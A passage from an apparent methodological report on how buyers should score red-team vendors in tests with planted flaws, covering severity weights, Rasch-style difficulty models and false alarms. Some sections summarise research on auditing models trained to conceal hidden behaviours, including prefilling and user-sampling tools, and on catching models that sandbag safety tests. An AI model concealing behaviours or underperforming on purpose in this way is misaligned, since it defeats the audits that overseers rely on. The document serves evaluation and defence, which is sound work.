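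These scales can contradict one another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, assigns a higher severity to a jailbreak that works on many vendors' models. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two jailbreaks as low severity on their own, though one worked on eight vendors' systems and the other on seven. The number of vendors affected is of little use in a planted test, because the organiser chose how many targets contain the flaw.

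Flaws can also be weighted by their dollar value. *BountyBench* (2025) values the flaws that AI agents detect by the bounties that companies paid for reports of them, and compares the total with the cost of running the agent. Dollar amounts can be added, unlike severity labels. But the size of a bounty depends on the company's budget and how hard it is to attract skilled testers, as well as on the harm, and hidden behaviours rarely have a market price. Bounties are also different from the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. This measures how well a model resists attack, and a model that is expensive to jailbreak may still do great harm once somebody has done it.

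The buyer can also estimate the loss directly, by multiplying the number of times the flaw would cause harm by the cost each time. Suppose one planted flaw would expose 200 customers' addresses before anyone noticed, at $150 per customer, and another would make the assistant grant 100 improper refunds of $40. The expected losses are $30,000 and $4,000, so the first flaw should weigh 7.5 times as much as the second. This works in principle for every kind of flaw, including a hidden behaviour that does slight harm in a million conversations. But the inputs are guesses, and for a rare disaster, such as a fatal prescription, they may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

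| Source of weights | What it measures | Fits well | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Ease of attack and damage to computer systems | Data leaks | Jailbreaks, hidden behaviours |
| AIVSS | CVSS plus the agent's autonomy, tools and memory | Agent misuse, data leaks from agents | Hidden behaviours |
| Owiredu-Ashley's levels | The worst thing the agent did | Agent misuse | Jailbreaks that only produce text |
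| Anthropic's draft | Extra help to hackers and how easily they could get it | Hacking jailbreaks | Data leaks, hidden behaviours |
| Scale AI's classes | Harmfulness of the request and of the help given | Jailbreaks | Data leaks, hidden behaviours |
| Bug bounties | What companies pay to learn of a flaw | Data leaks and other familiar security flaws | Hidden behaviours |
| Estimated loss | Frequency of harm times its cost | Any flaw with predictable costs | Rare disasters |

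A test that mixes all four kinds of flaw will probably need at least a rough estimate of the loss each flaw would cause, because no published scale covers all four kinds. The other scales can still help rank flaws of the same kind.

### Why severity labels cannot be added

Labels such as "critical", "high" and "moderate" rank flaws by severity but don't show how much more severe one is than another. Weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do weights of 10, 5 and 1, but vendor A wins under the first set and vendor B under the second.

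Using a scale's own numbers as weights does not solve this. If the weights are the midpoints of the CVSS bands, roughly 9.5 for critical, 8 for high and 5.5 for medium, A scores 71% and B 69%. Anthropic intends each of its levels to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, the weights are 25, 5 and 1, and B wins by 82% to 56%. OWASP warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 on AIVSS need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and tells users not to average scores across findings, though its own formula does arithmetic on CVSS scores. The buyer has to choose the weights as a separate judgement about harm, and use the labels only to sort seeds into groups.

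Even sorting flaws by severity is unreliable. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common software flaws. The users split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw's effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, which is barely better than chance agreement. This happened for all five flaws where the researchers examined the question. Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell in a different severity band. People who knew the CVSS documentation well did better, but about 30% of users had never read it. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

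Some of the disagreement comes from unclear descriptions. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one record may cover both an easy and a hard way to exploit a flaw. One organisation that assigns scores rated only the most damaging route, while others may blend the routes into one rating. The organiser of a planted test can avoid this by writing one specific scenario for each seed, including the users, data and tools involved, before anyone grades it.

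Some disagreement about severity will remain however clear the scenario is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers to questions about mental health. Their ratings for severity of harm had an intraclass correlation of 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging the three ratings raised the reliability only to 0.41. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views about what an AI system should do for a person in distress, so more training on the rating form would probably not have resolved the disagreement.

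Narrower questions can produce better agreement. Owiredu-Ashley tested three AI models as judges against a rule-based program on 188 records of agents' actions. The models matched the program's level in 86% to 97% of cases, and agreement among the three was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91). Half of the records showed no harm, which made the task easier. Judging whether an agent emailed an outsider is also much easier than judging how bad an answer about self-harm is.

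Agreement within one scale is little evidence that a different scale would give the same order. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for rating software flaws, including one that predicts the chance of exploitation and one that recommends how urgently to act. After correction for chance, agreement between CVSS and each of the others was almost exactly zero. This doesn't prove that any of the systems is wrong, because they measure different things, but it does mean that the choice of scale can affect which vendor scores highest.

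In the three-vendor test, a disagreement about the severity of two seeds could reverse the ranking. B found at least three critical seeds that A missed. If a second rater graded two of those as moderate, there would be 6 critical seeds and 22 moderate ones. Under weights 3, 2, 1, A would then score 46 out of 64 points (72%) and B would score 45 (70%). Under 10, 5, 1, B would still lead, by 75% to 69%. Two people should therefore grade every seed independently before the test, and the organiser should record any disagreements and check whether using the other grade changes the result.

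### What unequal weights cost

Steep weights make the score depend on fewer seeds, so luck plays a larger part in it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple measure of this loss, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of seed *i*. If a vendor has the same chance *p* of finding each seed, independently of the others, the variance of weighted recall is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₑff, the same as for ordinary recall in a test with *n*ₑff seeds. For weights 3, 2 and 1, the sum of the weights is 68 and the sum of their squares is 8 × 9 + 12 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 140, so the effective sample size is 68²/140, or 33. For weights 10, 5 and 1, it is 160²/1,120, or 23.

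| Weights | Effective number of seeds | Effect of one critical seed on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 2.5 points |
| 3, 2, 1 | 33 | 4.4 points |
| 10, 5, 1 | 23 | 6.3 points |
| 25, 5, 1 | 15 | 8.9 points |

With weights of 10, 5 and 1, the buyer's 40 seeds give only as much precision as 23 equally weighted seeds. The typical chance error in a vendor's score is about 32% larger than with equal weights, which widens confidence intervals. The last column also shows how much one mistake by the adjudicator can change a vendor's score. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, a wrong ruling on a critical seed moves the score by nearly nine percentage points, compared with less than half a point for a moderate seed.

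Kish's formula is only a guide here, since vendors don't find seeds of every severity equally often, but it is good enough for planning. Under weights of 10, 5 and 1, the buyer would need 70 seeds in the same proportions to get back to an effective size of 40. Alternatively, the buyer could keep 40 seeds but change the proportions to 20 critical, 12 high and 8 moderate, which gives an effective size of 31. With only eight moderate seeds, though, the buyer would learn much less about how well a vendor finds moderate flaws.

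### Alternatives to a single weighted number

The simplest alternative is to report recall separately for each severity band. A found 50% of the critical seeds, 67% of the high ones and 90% of the moderate ones, against B's 88%, 75% and 50%. These figures need no weights, and they show that A is better at finding moderate flaws and B is better at finding critical and high ones. They also show that C beats B in every band. They do not show whether A or B is better overall, and there are only eight critical seeds, so one more find would raise a vendor's critical recall by 12.5 points.

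A buyer who will not accept many missed critical flaws can set a minimum, such as 7 of the 8 critical seeds. B and C meet it and A does not, however many moderate flaws A finds. This suits the hospital whose assistant can change prescriptions. However, chance can decide whether a vendor near the minimum passes. A vendor that finds critical flaws 85% of the time would still find fewer than 7 of the 8 in about a third of tests.

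Agreeing a range of weights in advance is often the most practical choice. Suppose the buyer's security, legal and product teams can't agree on exact weights, but all accept that a critical flaw is worth between 3 and 10 moderate ones, and a high flaw between 2 and 5 but never more than a critical one. A would lead only if 3*c* + *h* were under 8, and the smallest value in this range is 3 × 3 + 2 = 11. B therefore leads by 4 to 19 percentage points under every set of weights the teams accept. If one team had insisted that a critical flaw might be worth only 1.5 moderate ones, the ranking would have depended on the weights, and the buyer should have reported that severity alone does not separate A from B.

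The range of weights has to be set before the results come in. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to keep vendor A could choose reasonable-looking weights that put it first, such as the midpoints of the CVSS bands.

A sensible report always gives recall for each severity band and a weighted figure with the agreed range beside it. A minimum is worth adding only if the buyer would reject a vendor for missing it.

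### Grading the vendor's own severity ratings

Vendors normally rate the severity of each finding, and buyers use the ratings to decide what to fix first. A vendor that rates a critical flaw as moderate may leave the buyer exposed for months, and one that rates everything as critical doesn't help the buyer set priorities. Since the organiser has already assigned a severity to every planted flaw, it can also score vendors on how well their ratings match.

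For the comparison to be fair, every vendor must receive the severity scale and a description of how the system will be used. Otherwise a vendor may rate a leak as minor because nobody told it the records were medical. The organiser can also require a sentence of reasoning with each rating.

Suppose A and B rated the seeds they found as follows:

| Organiser's grade | Vendor A's ratings | Vendor B's ratings |
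|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 critical, 1 high, 1 moderate | 7 critical |
| High | 6 high, 2 moderate | 6 critical, 3 high |
| Moderate | 18 moderate | 2 critical, 5 high, 3 moderate |

A rated 26 of 30 seeds correctly (87%) and B rated 13 of 26 correctly (50%). But A's wrong ratings were all too low, and A gave them to half of the critical seeds it found, while B's wrong ratings were all too high. Owiredu-Ashley's study of AI judges suggests better measures than simple agreement, including the average size of the error in levels and the average error with its sign kept. On average, A's ratings are 0.17 levels too low and B's are 0.58 levels too high.

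Averages can still hide the worst errors. The three AI judges in that study rated severity slightly too high overall, but all three scored every chain of increasingly harmful actions as level 4 instead of the correct level 6. The organiser should therefore list the vendor's ratings of critical seeds separately.

One natural way to penalize under-rating is to award only the points for the severity the vendor reported. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, A's critical seeds would earn 20 + 5 + 1 = 26 points rather than 40, and its high-severity seeds would earn 30 + 2 = 32 rather than 40. Its moderate seeds would still earn 18 points, so A's score would fall from 61% to 48%. B would stay at 78% because it never rated a flaw too low.

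Used alone, this rule would teach vendors to call every flaw critical. There has to be a charge for inflation as well, and its size affects how a vendor behaves when it is unsure. Suppose a vendor believes that a flaw is critical with probability *q* and otherwise high. If it reports "high" and the flaw is critical, it loses 5 points. If it reports "critical" and the flaw is only high, it pays the inflation charge, *I*. Reporting "critical" is the better bet when 5*q* is greater than *I*(1 − *q*), that is, when

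$$q > \frac{I}{5 + I}$$

If the penalty is 5 points for each level a rating is too high, the vendor should report "critical" only when it thinks the flaw is more likely than not to be critical. If the penalty is 1 point, it should do so whenever the chance exceeds 17%. The buyer can set the penalty by deciding how many unnecessary emergencies it would accept to avoid leaving one critical flaw in the queue. Vendor B's ratings are too high by 15 levels in total. A penalty of 1 point per level lowers its score from 78% to 69%, and a penalty of 5 points lowers it to 31%, below vendor A's 48%. B stays ahead if the penalty is below about 3.3 points per level.

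The organiser shouldn't expect a vendor's severity ratings to match the answer key perfectly. In a study by Wunder and colleagues, participants who rated the same flaw twice chose the same severity only 57% of the time, so a vendor that is one level off on some seeds may be no worse than a competent analyst. If the organiser's two raters disagreed about a seed, either rating should count as correct.

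The answer key may also be biased. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI laboratories have an incentive to downplay the severity of jailbreaks reported by outside researchers. A laboratory that graded its own planted flaws too low would penalise vendors for rating them correctly. Using an outside grader reduces that risk, as does letting vendors appeal against a grade with evidence of greater harm. If an appeal succeeds, the organiser should correct the grade for every vendor and recalculate all the scores.

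## Weighting flaws by difficulty

A flaw's difficulty is how unlikely a competent tester is to find it, whatever harm it could do. Severity weights reflect only the harm, and a critical flaw can be easy to find. If a hospital assistant changes a prescription for anyone who asks, someone could die, but almost any tester would notice within minutes. If the same assistant misspells the hospital's name only when the user writes in Welsh and attaches two files, most testers will miss it, even though it hardly matters.

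An organiser could give extra points for finding hard planted flaws, because a buyer pays an outside vendor to find what its own staff would miss. The organiser could just as reasonably deduct extra points for missing easy ones, because attackers will probably find those first, but this policy would favour different vendors.

Suppose the buyer in the three-vendor test ran an off-the-shelf scanner on the targets beforehand, and it found 25 of the 40 seeds. If we call those 25 easy and the other 15 hard, the vendors' results might divide like this:

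| Seeds | Planted | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (the scanner found them) | 25 | 22 | 16 | 24 |
| Hard (the scanner missed them) | 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| All seeds | 40 | 30 | 26 | 36 |

If an easy seed is worth 1 point and a hard one *w* points, A scores 22 + 8*w* and B scores 16 + 10*w*. A outscores B if *w* is below 3, and B outscores A if *w* is above 3. C outscores both for any *w*.

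### Competence minus difficulty

Laboratory testing has a scoring method that takes difficulty into account. Uhlig, Bläul and Frost (2015), in *Qualitative PT data analysis with easy-to-interpret scores*, proposed it for proficiency tests (the "PT" of the title) with yes-or-no results. If *p* is the probability that a laboratory gets a particular task right, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{competence} - \text{difficulty}$$

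The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. A vendor with competence 1 facing a seed of difficulty 0 has log-odds of 1. Its odds are therefore e¹, or 2.72 to 1, and it finds the seed 73% of the time. If the difficulty is 2, the log-odds are −1 and the vendor finds the seed 27% of the time. When competence equals difficulty, the vendor finds the seed 50% of the time.

Exam designers call this the Rasch model. It is the simplest of the item response models, which estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

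One might expect a model with difficulty in it to reward vendors for finding hard seeds. It doesn't, as long as every vendor faces the same seeds. Write θ for a vendor's competence and *b*ᵢ for the difficulty of seed *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the vendor found that seed and 0 if it didn't. If the results for different seeds are independent, the probability of the vendor's whole set of results is

$$\prod_i \frac{e^{x_i(\theta-b_i)}}{1+e^{\theta-b_i}} = \frac{e^{r\theta}\; e^{-\sum x_i b_i}}{\prod_i \left(1+e^{\theta-b_i}\right)}$$

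where *r* is the number of seeds found. The estimate of θ is the value that makes this probability as large as possible. Only the factor containing Σ*x*ᵢ*b*ᵢ depends on which seeds the vendor found, and θ does not appear in it, so it cannot change where the maximum is. The denominator is the same function of θ for every vendor. That leaves *r*, and a larger *r* always gives a larger estimate.

If two vendors find the same number of seeds and one finds more of the hard ones, that vendor must have missed more of the easy ones. Finding a hard seed is evidence of skill and missing an easy one is evidence against it, and in this model the two cancel exactly. With difficulties of 0 for easy seeds and 2 for hard ones, the estimated competences are 2.1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3.3 for C. If B had found all 15 hard seeds and only 11 easy ones, its estimate would still be 1.5.

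In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real software projects to make 250 tasks. Eleven AI agents attempted every task four times, trying to find and repair the vulnerabilities. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to the results, and its ability estimates put the agents in the same order as their plain success rates.

A buyer may still award 4 points for each hard seed, which would put B ahead of A by 56 to 54. Like the severity weights, this choice reflects what the buyer values. The buyer can't justify it by saying that a model of difficulty shows B is more skilled, because the model ranks A higher.

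The model is still useful for spotting odd results. A vendor with B's total should have found about 20 easy seeds and 6 hard ones, but B found 16 and 10, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. B may work very differently from the scanner, or it may have learned about some of the hard seeds in advance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check on language models they had told to be extra cautious on only some of the questions in a safety test. The check caught at least 80% of these models, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

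### Punishing misses that others avoided

Uhlig and colleagues turn a laboratory's competence into an L-score by subtracting the average competence and dividing by the standard error. An L-score below −2 means the laboratory is significantly less competent than average. Their example is a test in which 28 laboratories tried to identify nine highly infectious pathogens. The laboratories got 227 of 252 results right, but nine laboratories missed the fifth pathogen and none missed the first or sixth.

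Bläul and Uhlig (2014), in *Qualitative PT data analysis with easy-to-interpret scores*, compared two ways of deciding which laboratories had done badly. A rule that treats all nine pathogens as equally hard requires at least six correct results, and only one laboratory failed it. The L-score flagged the four laboratories with the lowest counts (one found five pathogens and three found six). In effect, it raised the cut-off without changing which laboratories ranked lowest.

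The threshold for a poor score can be stricter when tasks differ in difficulty, because luck plays a smaller part. Bläul and Uhlig give the example of 12 samples, each of which a laboratory has a 50% chance of identifying. About 96% of such laboratories would get between three and nine right. If six samples instead have a 95% chance and six have a 5% chance, the average is still six, but 95% of laboratories would get between five and seven. A score of three would therefore be unremarkable on the first test but clearly below average on the second.

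Beavis, Wilson and Sykes (2019), in *Quantitative scores for binary qualitative proficiency testing*, object that a laboratory can get everything right and still not earn an above-average L-score if the others also do well. Perfect results also cause a technical problem. Fourteen of the 28 laboratories made no mistakes, and the θ that best fits a perfect record is infinite, so the software has to treat extreme competence as improbable.

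Their alternative, the a-score, depends on how many other laboratories got the same result right. A correct result scores 0. If a share *p* of the laboratories detected a pathogen, and this was the majority, then a laboratory that missed it scores

$$a = \frac{(1-p) - p}{0.0524}$$

where 0.0524 is a fixed measure of spread that they derived from past tests of food samples. To combine results, they square the a-scores, add them up and divide by the number of pathogens. They call a combined score of 11.5 or more unsatisfactory, and any lower score above zero questionable.

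Eight of the 28 laboratories missed exactly one pathogen. Their L-scores would all be equal, but their a-scores are very different:

| The one pathogen missed | Laboratories that missed it | a-score for the miss | Combined score | Laboratories with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 9 of 28 | −6.9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Ninth | 4 of 28 | −13.7 | 20.9 | 1 |
| Third | 1 of 28 | −17.6 | 34.4 | 1 |

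The last laboratory scores more than six times worse than the first six because nobody else made its mistake. Uhlig later helped design a similar score, which *Approaches for assessing lab performance from nonbinary qualitative PT data* (Uhlig and Colson, 2023) applies to laboratories that compare cartridges with firearms. A laboratory that wrongly declared a match scored 2.91 (higher is worse) on a set where 3.7% of laboratories gave a wrong answer, and 1.84 on a set where 57.4% did.

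This approach suits a buyer who worries most about attackers with ordinary skills, since a flaw that most vendors find is probably one that those attackers would find too. But it works badly in a test with only a few vendors. In a three-vendor test, every miss of a seed that both rivals found gets the same a-score, −6.4, so the score doesn't reflect how hard each of those seeds was to find. The formula also treats the majority's answer as correct, so if only one vendor finds a seed, the organiser has to overrule the majority's answer that the flaw isn't there.

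Beavis and colleagues recommend leaving a pathogen out of the evaluation when the laboratories disagree too much about it, as they did on the fifth pathogen. Excluding it would have given perfect scores to six laboratories that had missed a real pathogen. Leaving an item out is sensible if the right answer is in doubt, but an organiser who planted a flaw and checked that it works already knows the right answer.

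A vendor's a-score also depends on who else enters. If two weak vendors join the test, some of vendor A's misses become more excusable even though A's results haven't changed. A bonus for hard seeds has the same problem if the organiser works out difficulty from the competitors' results.

### Seeds that differ in discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that competence makes the same difference on every seed. In practice, good vendors may nearly always find one seed and poor vendors nearly always miss it, while another turns up more or less at random because the behaviour appears in only a few conversations. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each seed a discrimination, *a*ᵢ, which multiplies the gap between competence and difficulty:

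$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i(\theta - b_i)$$

In the two-parameter model, the estimate of competence depends on Σ*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the total discrimination of the seeds found. The model therefore weights seeds by discrimination, not difficulty. A seed with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as one with 0.5, even if the second is much harder to find.

The results can look unfair. *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to 63,498 students who sat the mathematics test for admission to Chilean universities. Nearly all of them (97.7%) scored higher than at least one student who had answered at least as many questions correctly, and harder ones. One student with 50 correct answers outscored 231 others who had also answered 50 correctly, but on harder questions. An organiser would have trouble explaining such a result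 to the losing vendor.

Discrimination varies a great deal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted these models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. In every benchmark, the most discriminating questions had about ten times the discrimination of the least, and they could reject the assumption that all questions discriminate equally. But measuring discrimination takes many test-takers. The researchers split the language models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. On one benchmark, those questions had only 28% as much discrimination when checked on the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. If about a hundred test-takers can give estimates this unreliable, three vendors are too few to estimate discrimination at all, and a plain count is safer.

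### Vendors that face different seeds

Difficulty affects the ranking when vendors are tested on different planted flaws. This will eventually happen, because an organiser who reuses flaws every year has to assume that vendors have heard about them.

Suppose a fourth vendor, D, takes next year's test, which has 10 easy seeds and 30 hard ones, and finds 26. Its recall is 65%, the same as B's and below A's 75%. But with difficulty again set to 0 for easy seeds and 2 for hard ones, D's estimated competence is 2.3, above A's 2.1. The model predicts that A would find only 24 or 25 of the seeds in D's test. Here the L-score model corrects for the unfairness of D's harder test, which a plain count cannot do.

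The correction is only as accurate as the difficulties it uses, which must be on the same scale for both tests. It also assumes that the model fits. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) calls the aim "specific objectivity", meaning that a comparison between two students should not depend on which questions they answered. Real tests only approximate this. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their 250 tasks and kept 150 secret. The eleven agents ranked similarly on the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.82), but Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first on the secret ones.

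### Seeds that are hard for one tester and easy for another

In the Rasch model, a more competent vendor is more likely than a less competent one to find any given planted flaw. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues contradict this.

The researchers built 56 models, four for each of the 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model on examples of discreet answers, and for half the models they also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

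The auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and then submitted ten guesses, which a language model checked. Three of the tools bypass the usual chat format. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the automated versions, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

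| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had learned from examples not to disclose it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and been penalised for disclosing it. With automated text completion, it identified the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document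 resembles that training. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The averages hide the opposite effects that Petri's summaries had on two behaviours. The summaries cut finds of the animal-welfare behaviour from 60 to 37 of 64 runs but raised finds of deference to users from 17 to 41. In log-odds, the scale used by the L-score model, the chat-only agent appears more competent by 2.4 units on animal welfare but less competent by 1.6 on deference. The model cannot produce both results because it gives each set-up a single competence and each behaviour a single difficulty.

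The reversal has plausible explanations. Petri holds conversations of up to 15 turns, which Sheshadri and colleagues suggest helps with behaviours that single questions reveal only inconsistently. But its standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, following Petri's leads and missing things they would otherwise have found.

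The agent rarely found some other behaviours by chatting but almost always found them with the right tool. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with automated prefilling. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, but on one model it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with automated user sampling. This worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when asked to write the user's message.

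Red-team vendors differ in their people, tools and habits, so a seed that is hard for one may be easy for another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sorted their tasks into ten classes of weakness, and each of the four best agents led at least one class outright. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained 47% of the variation between language models' results across eight benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77%. An organiser who labels a seed "hard" should therefore record who found it hard, and report recall separately for each kind of flaw, such as data leaks and hidden behaviours.

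### Ways to measure difficulty

The cheapest way to estimate a flaw's difficulty is to ask an expert, ideally someone who did not plant it, because the person who planted it knows the trigger and will find it hard to imagine searching without that knowledge. An expert can also judge a flaw before anyone has tested it, so the organiser can still adjust it. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls a task's difficulty through settings such as the size of the program, the number of planted vulnerabilities and the number of routes to each one. It treats these settings as a first guess, then estimates the real difficulty from agents' results.

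Organisers can measure how hard flaws are to find by running a baseline tool, instead of relying on opinion. After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs to try to make it crash, on the competition's targets. They gave it 16 processor cores for each entry point and up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted a bug as findable if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted bugs (30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java). An organiser could do the same before a test begins.

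The baseline was a rough guide to what the competitors found. The competitors found 22 of the 29 bugs that the fuzzer missed, mostly because their language models could work out what complicated inputs had to look like. They also missed some bugs that the fuzzer found, usually for mundane reasons such as running out of disk space. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C bugs easy, to test how well the systems repaired bugs and recognised duplicates, and the fuzzer found most of those. The baseline results therefore matched the experts' judgement that these bugs were easy, but neither predicted which systems would break down.

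An organiser can also estimate difficulty from the vendors' own results, which measures how hard each flaw was for the vendors being scored. With three vendors, however, a planted flaw can be found by none, one, two or all of them, so there are only four levels of difficulty, and the estimates for "none" and "all" are infinite. More data does not necessarily solve this. According to *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), the obvious method of estimating all abilities and difficulties together does not converge on the right values, because each new test-taker or question adds another unknown. Other statistical methods avoid this problem but need far more than three test-takers.

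If there are too few vendors to fit the model, an organiser could run 20 different agents on the seeds and fit it to their results, even if some agents skip some seeds. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a partly filled table of agents and tasks. Given one success and one failure from the table, the model assigned the success a higher probability about 94% of the time. These estimates would measure difficulty for AI agents, however, and a human specialist might find some of the hardest seeds obvious.

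Whichever method the organiser uses, a planted flaw can look hard to find because it barely works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside their main set. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. A vendor that misses the flaw in one of the other six may have tested the model thoroughly and seen little sign of it.

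### Whether difficulty should affect the score

A seed that every vendor finds, or that none finds, doesn't help a buyer choose between them, because it changes every vendor's count by the same amount. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 20 of the 250 tasks were too hard for all eleven agents. In the Rasch model, the information that a seed gives about a vendor's competence is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the vendor's chance of finding it. It is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. When *p* is 95%, it is less than 0.05, so about five such seeds give as much information as one that the vendor has a 50% chance of finding.

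Seeds that every vendor finds, or that none finds, do change the recall percentages. If the buyer had added ten seeds that all three vendors found, A's recall would have risen from 75% to 80% and B's from 65% to 72%. If nobody had found the ten added seeds, A's recall would have fallen to 60% and B's to 52%. A is four seeds ahead of B in every case. An advertised "80% recall" therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the difficulty of the test.

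A few seeds at both extremes are still worth including. An easy critical seed shows whether a vendor did the basic work on a target, and a buyer would want to know if a vendor missed it. A very hard seed gives a better vendor the chance to stand out next year. Most seeds, though, should be ones the organiser expects some vendors to find and others to miss.

Difficulty can help an organiser choose which flaws to plant, even if it never enters the score. Luo and colleagues took this furthest. They used each round of results to pick or build the next tasks where they knew least about the agents' abilities, and got comparable estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks. Human vendors need days or weeks to search a target, so an organiser can't adapt the test after every find, but can adjust the mix of planted flaws between rounds.

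There are good arguments for giving every seed of the same severity the same points, regardless of difficulty. Vendors can understand the score, and it doesn't depend on how their rivals perform. A bonus for hard seeds would also encourage vendors to hunt for exotic flaws and neglect the ordinary ones that most attackers use. Because difficulty varies so much between testers, the bonus would partly reward a vendor for differing from whatever tool or expert set the difficulty.

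The best argument against weighting all seeds equally is that the buyer's own scanner found 25 of the 40, a recall of 62.5% and only one seed fewer than B. A buyer who runs that scanner anyway gains nothing when a vendor finds the same 25 flaws again. For this buyer, the useful figure is the number of seeds a vendor found that the scanner missed. B found 10 of these and A found 8. Using this figure gives the 25 easy seeds a weight of zero, which is justified because it measures what the buyer would be paying for. A buyer with no scanner has no reason to discount the easy seeds.

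For most tests, equal points with separate figures for easy and hard seeds are enough. The buyer can then see that A is more thorough on easy flaws and B somewhat better on hard ones. If the buyer wants a bonus or a discount, it should fix the amount before the test, using difficulty estimates that don't come from the competing vendors.

Difficulty has to enter the calculation only when linking one year's test to the next, because D's 65% and A's 75% can't be compared without it. The usual method is to reuse some seeds in both years and use them to put the rest on one scale. If those seeds leak, they will look easier than they are, and the model will overestimate both the skill of the second year's vendors and the difficulty of the new seeds. A safer method is to run the same automated agents, frozen, on both years' seeds. The organiser should save the exact model versions and tools, since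 an improved agent would make the new seeds look easier than the old ones.

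## Charging for false alarms

Neither severity weights nor a bonus for hard seeds accounts for false alarms, so vendor C leads with either one, even though it filed 160 false alarms, compared with 24 for B and six for A. Before penalising false alarms, the organiser has to decide how to measure them and how large the penalty for each should be.

### Why there is no false-positive rate

The usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of negative cases wrongly classified as positive. For a medical test, this is the share of healthy people who test positive. The organisers of laboratory proficiency tests can calculate it because they know how many of their samples are negative.

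A red-team test has no such number, because nobody can list the flaws an AI system doesn't have, and any guess would be arbitrary. C raised 160 false alarms on 12 targets. Its false-positive rate would be 13% if the organiser assumed that each target lacked 100 possible flaws, but 1.3% if the organiser assumed 1,000.

Precision avoids this problem because it uses only what the vendor reported, but it depends on how many flaws the organiser planted. Suppose a vendor has 75% recall and files six false alarms, and the targets contain no flaws other than the planted ones. With 40 planted flaws, it finds 30, so its precision is 30/36, or 83%. With only 10, it would find 7.5 on average, and its precision would be 7.5/13.5, or 56%, though it was no more careless. Precision is fair for comparing vendors on the same targets, but a buyer whose own systems have fewer flaws should expect lower precision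 on them.

### Clean targets and decoys

The false-alarm rate on clean targets doesn't depend on the number of seeds. On the four clean targets, A filed 0.25 false alarms per target, B filed 2 and C filed 12.5. The rates on the seeded targets were similar (0.6, 2 and 13.75).

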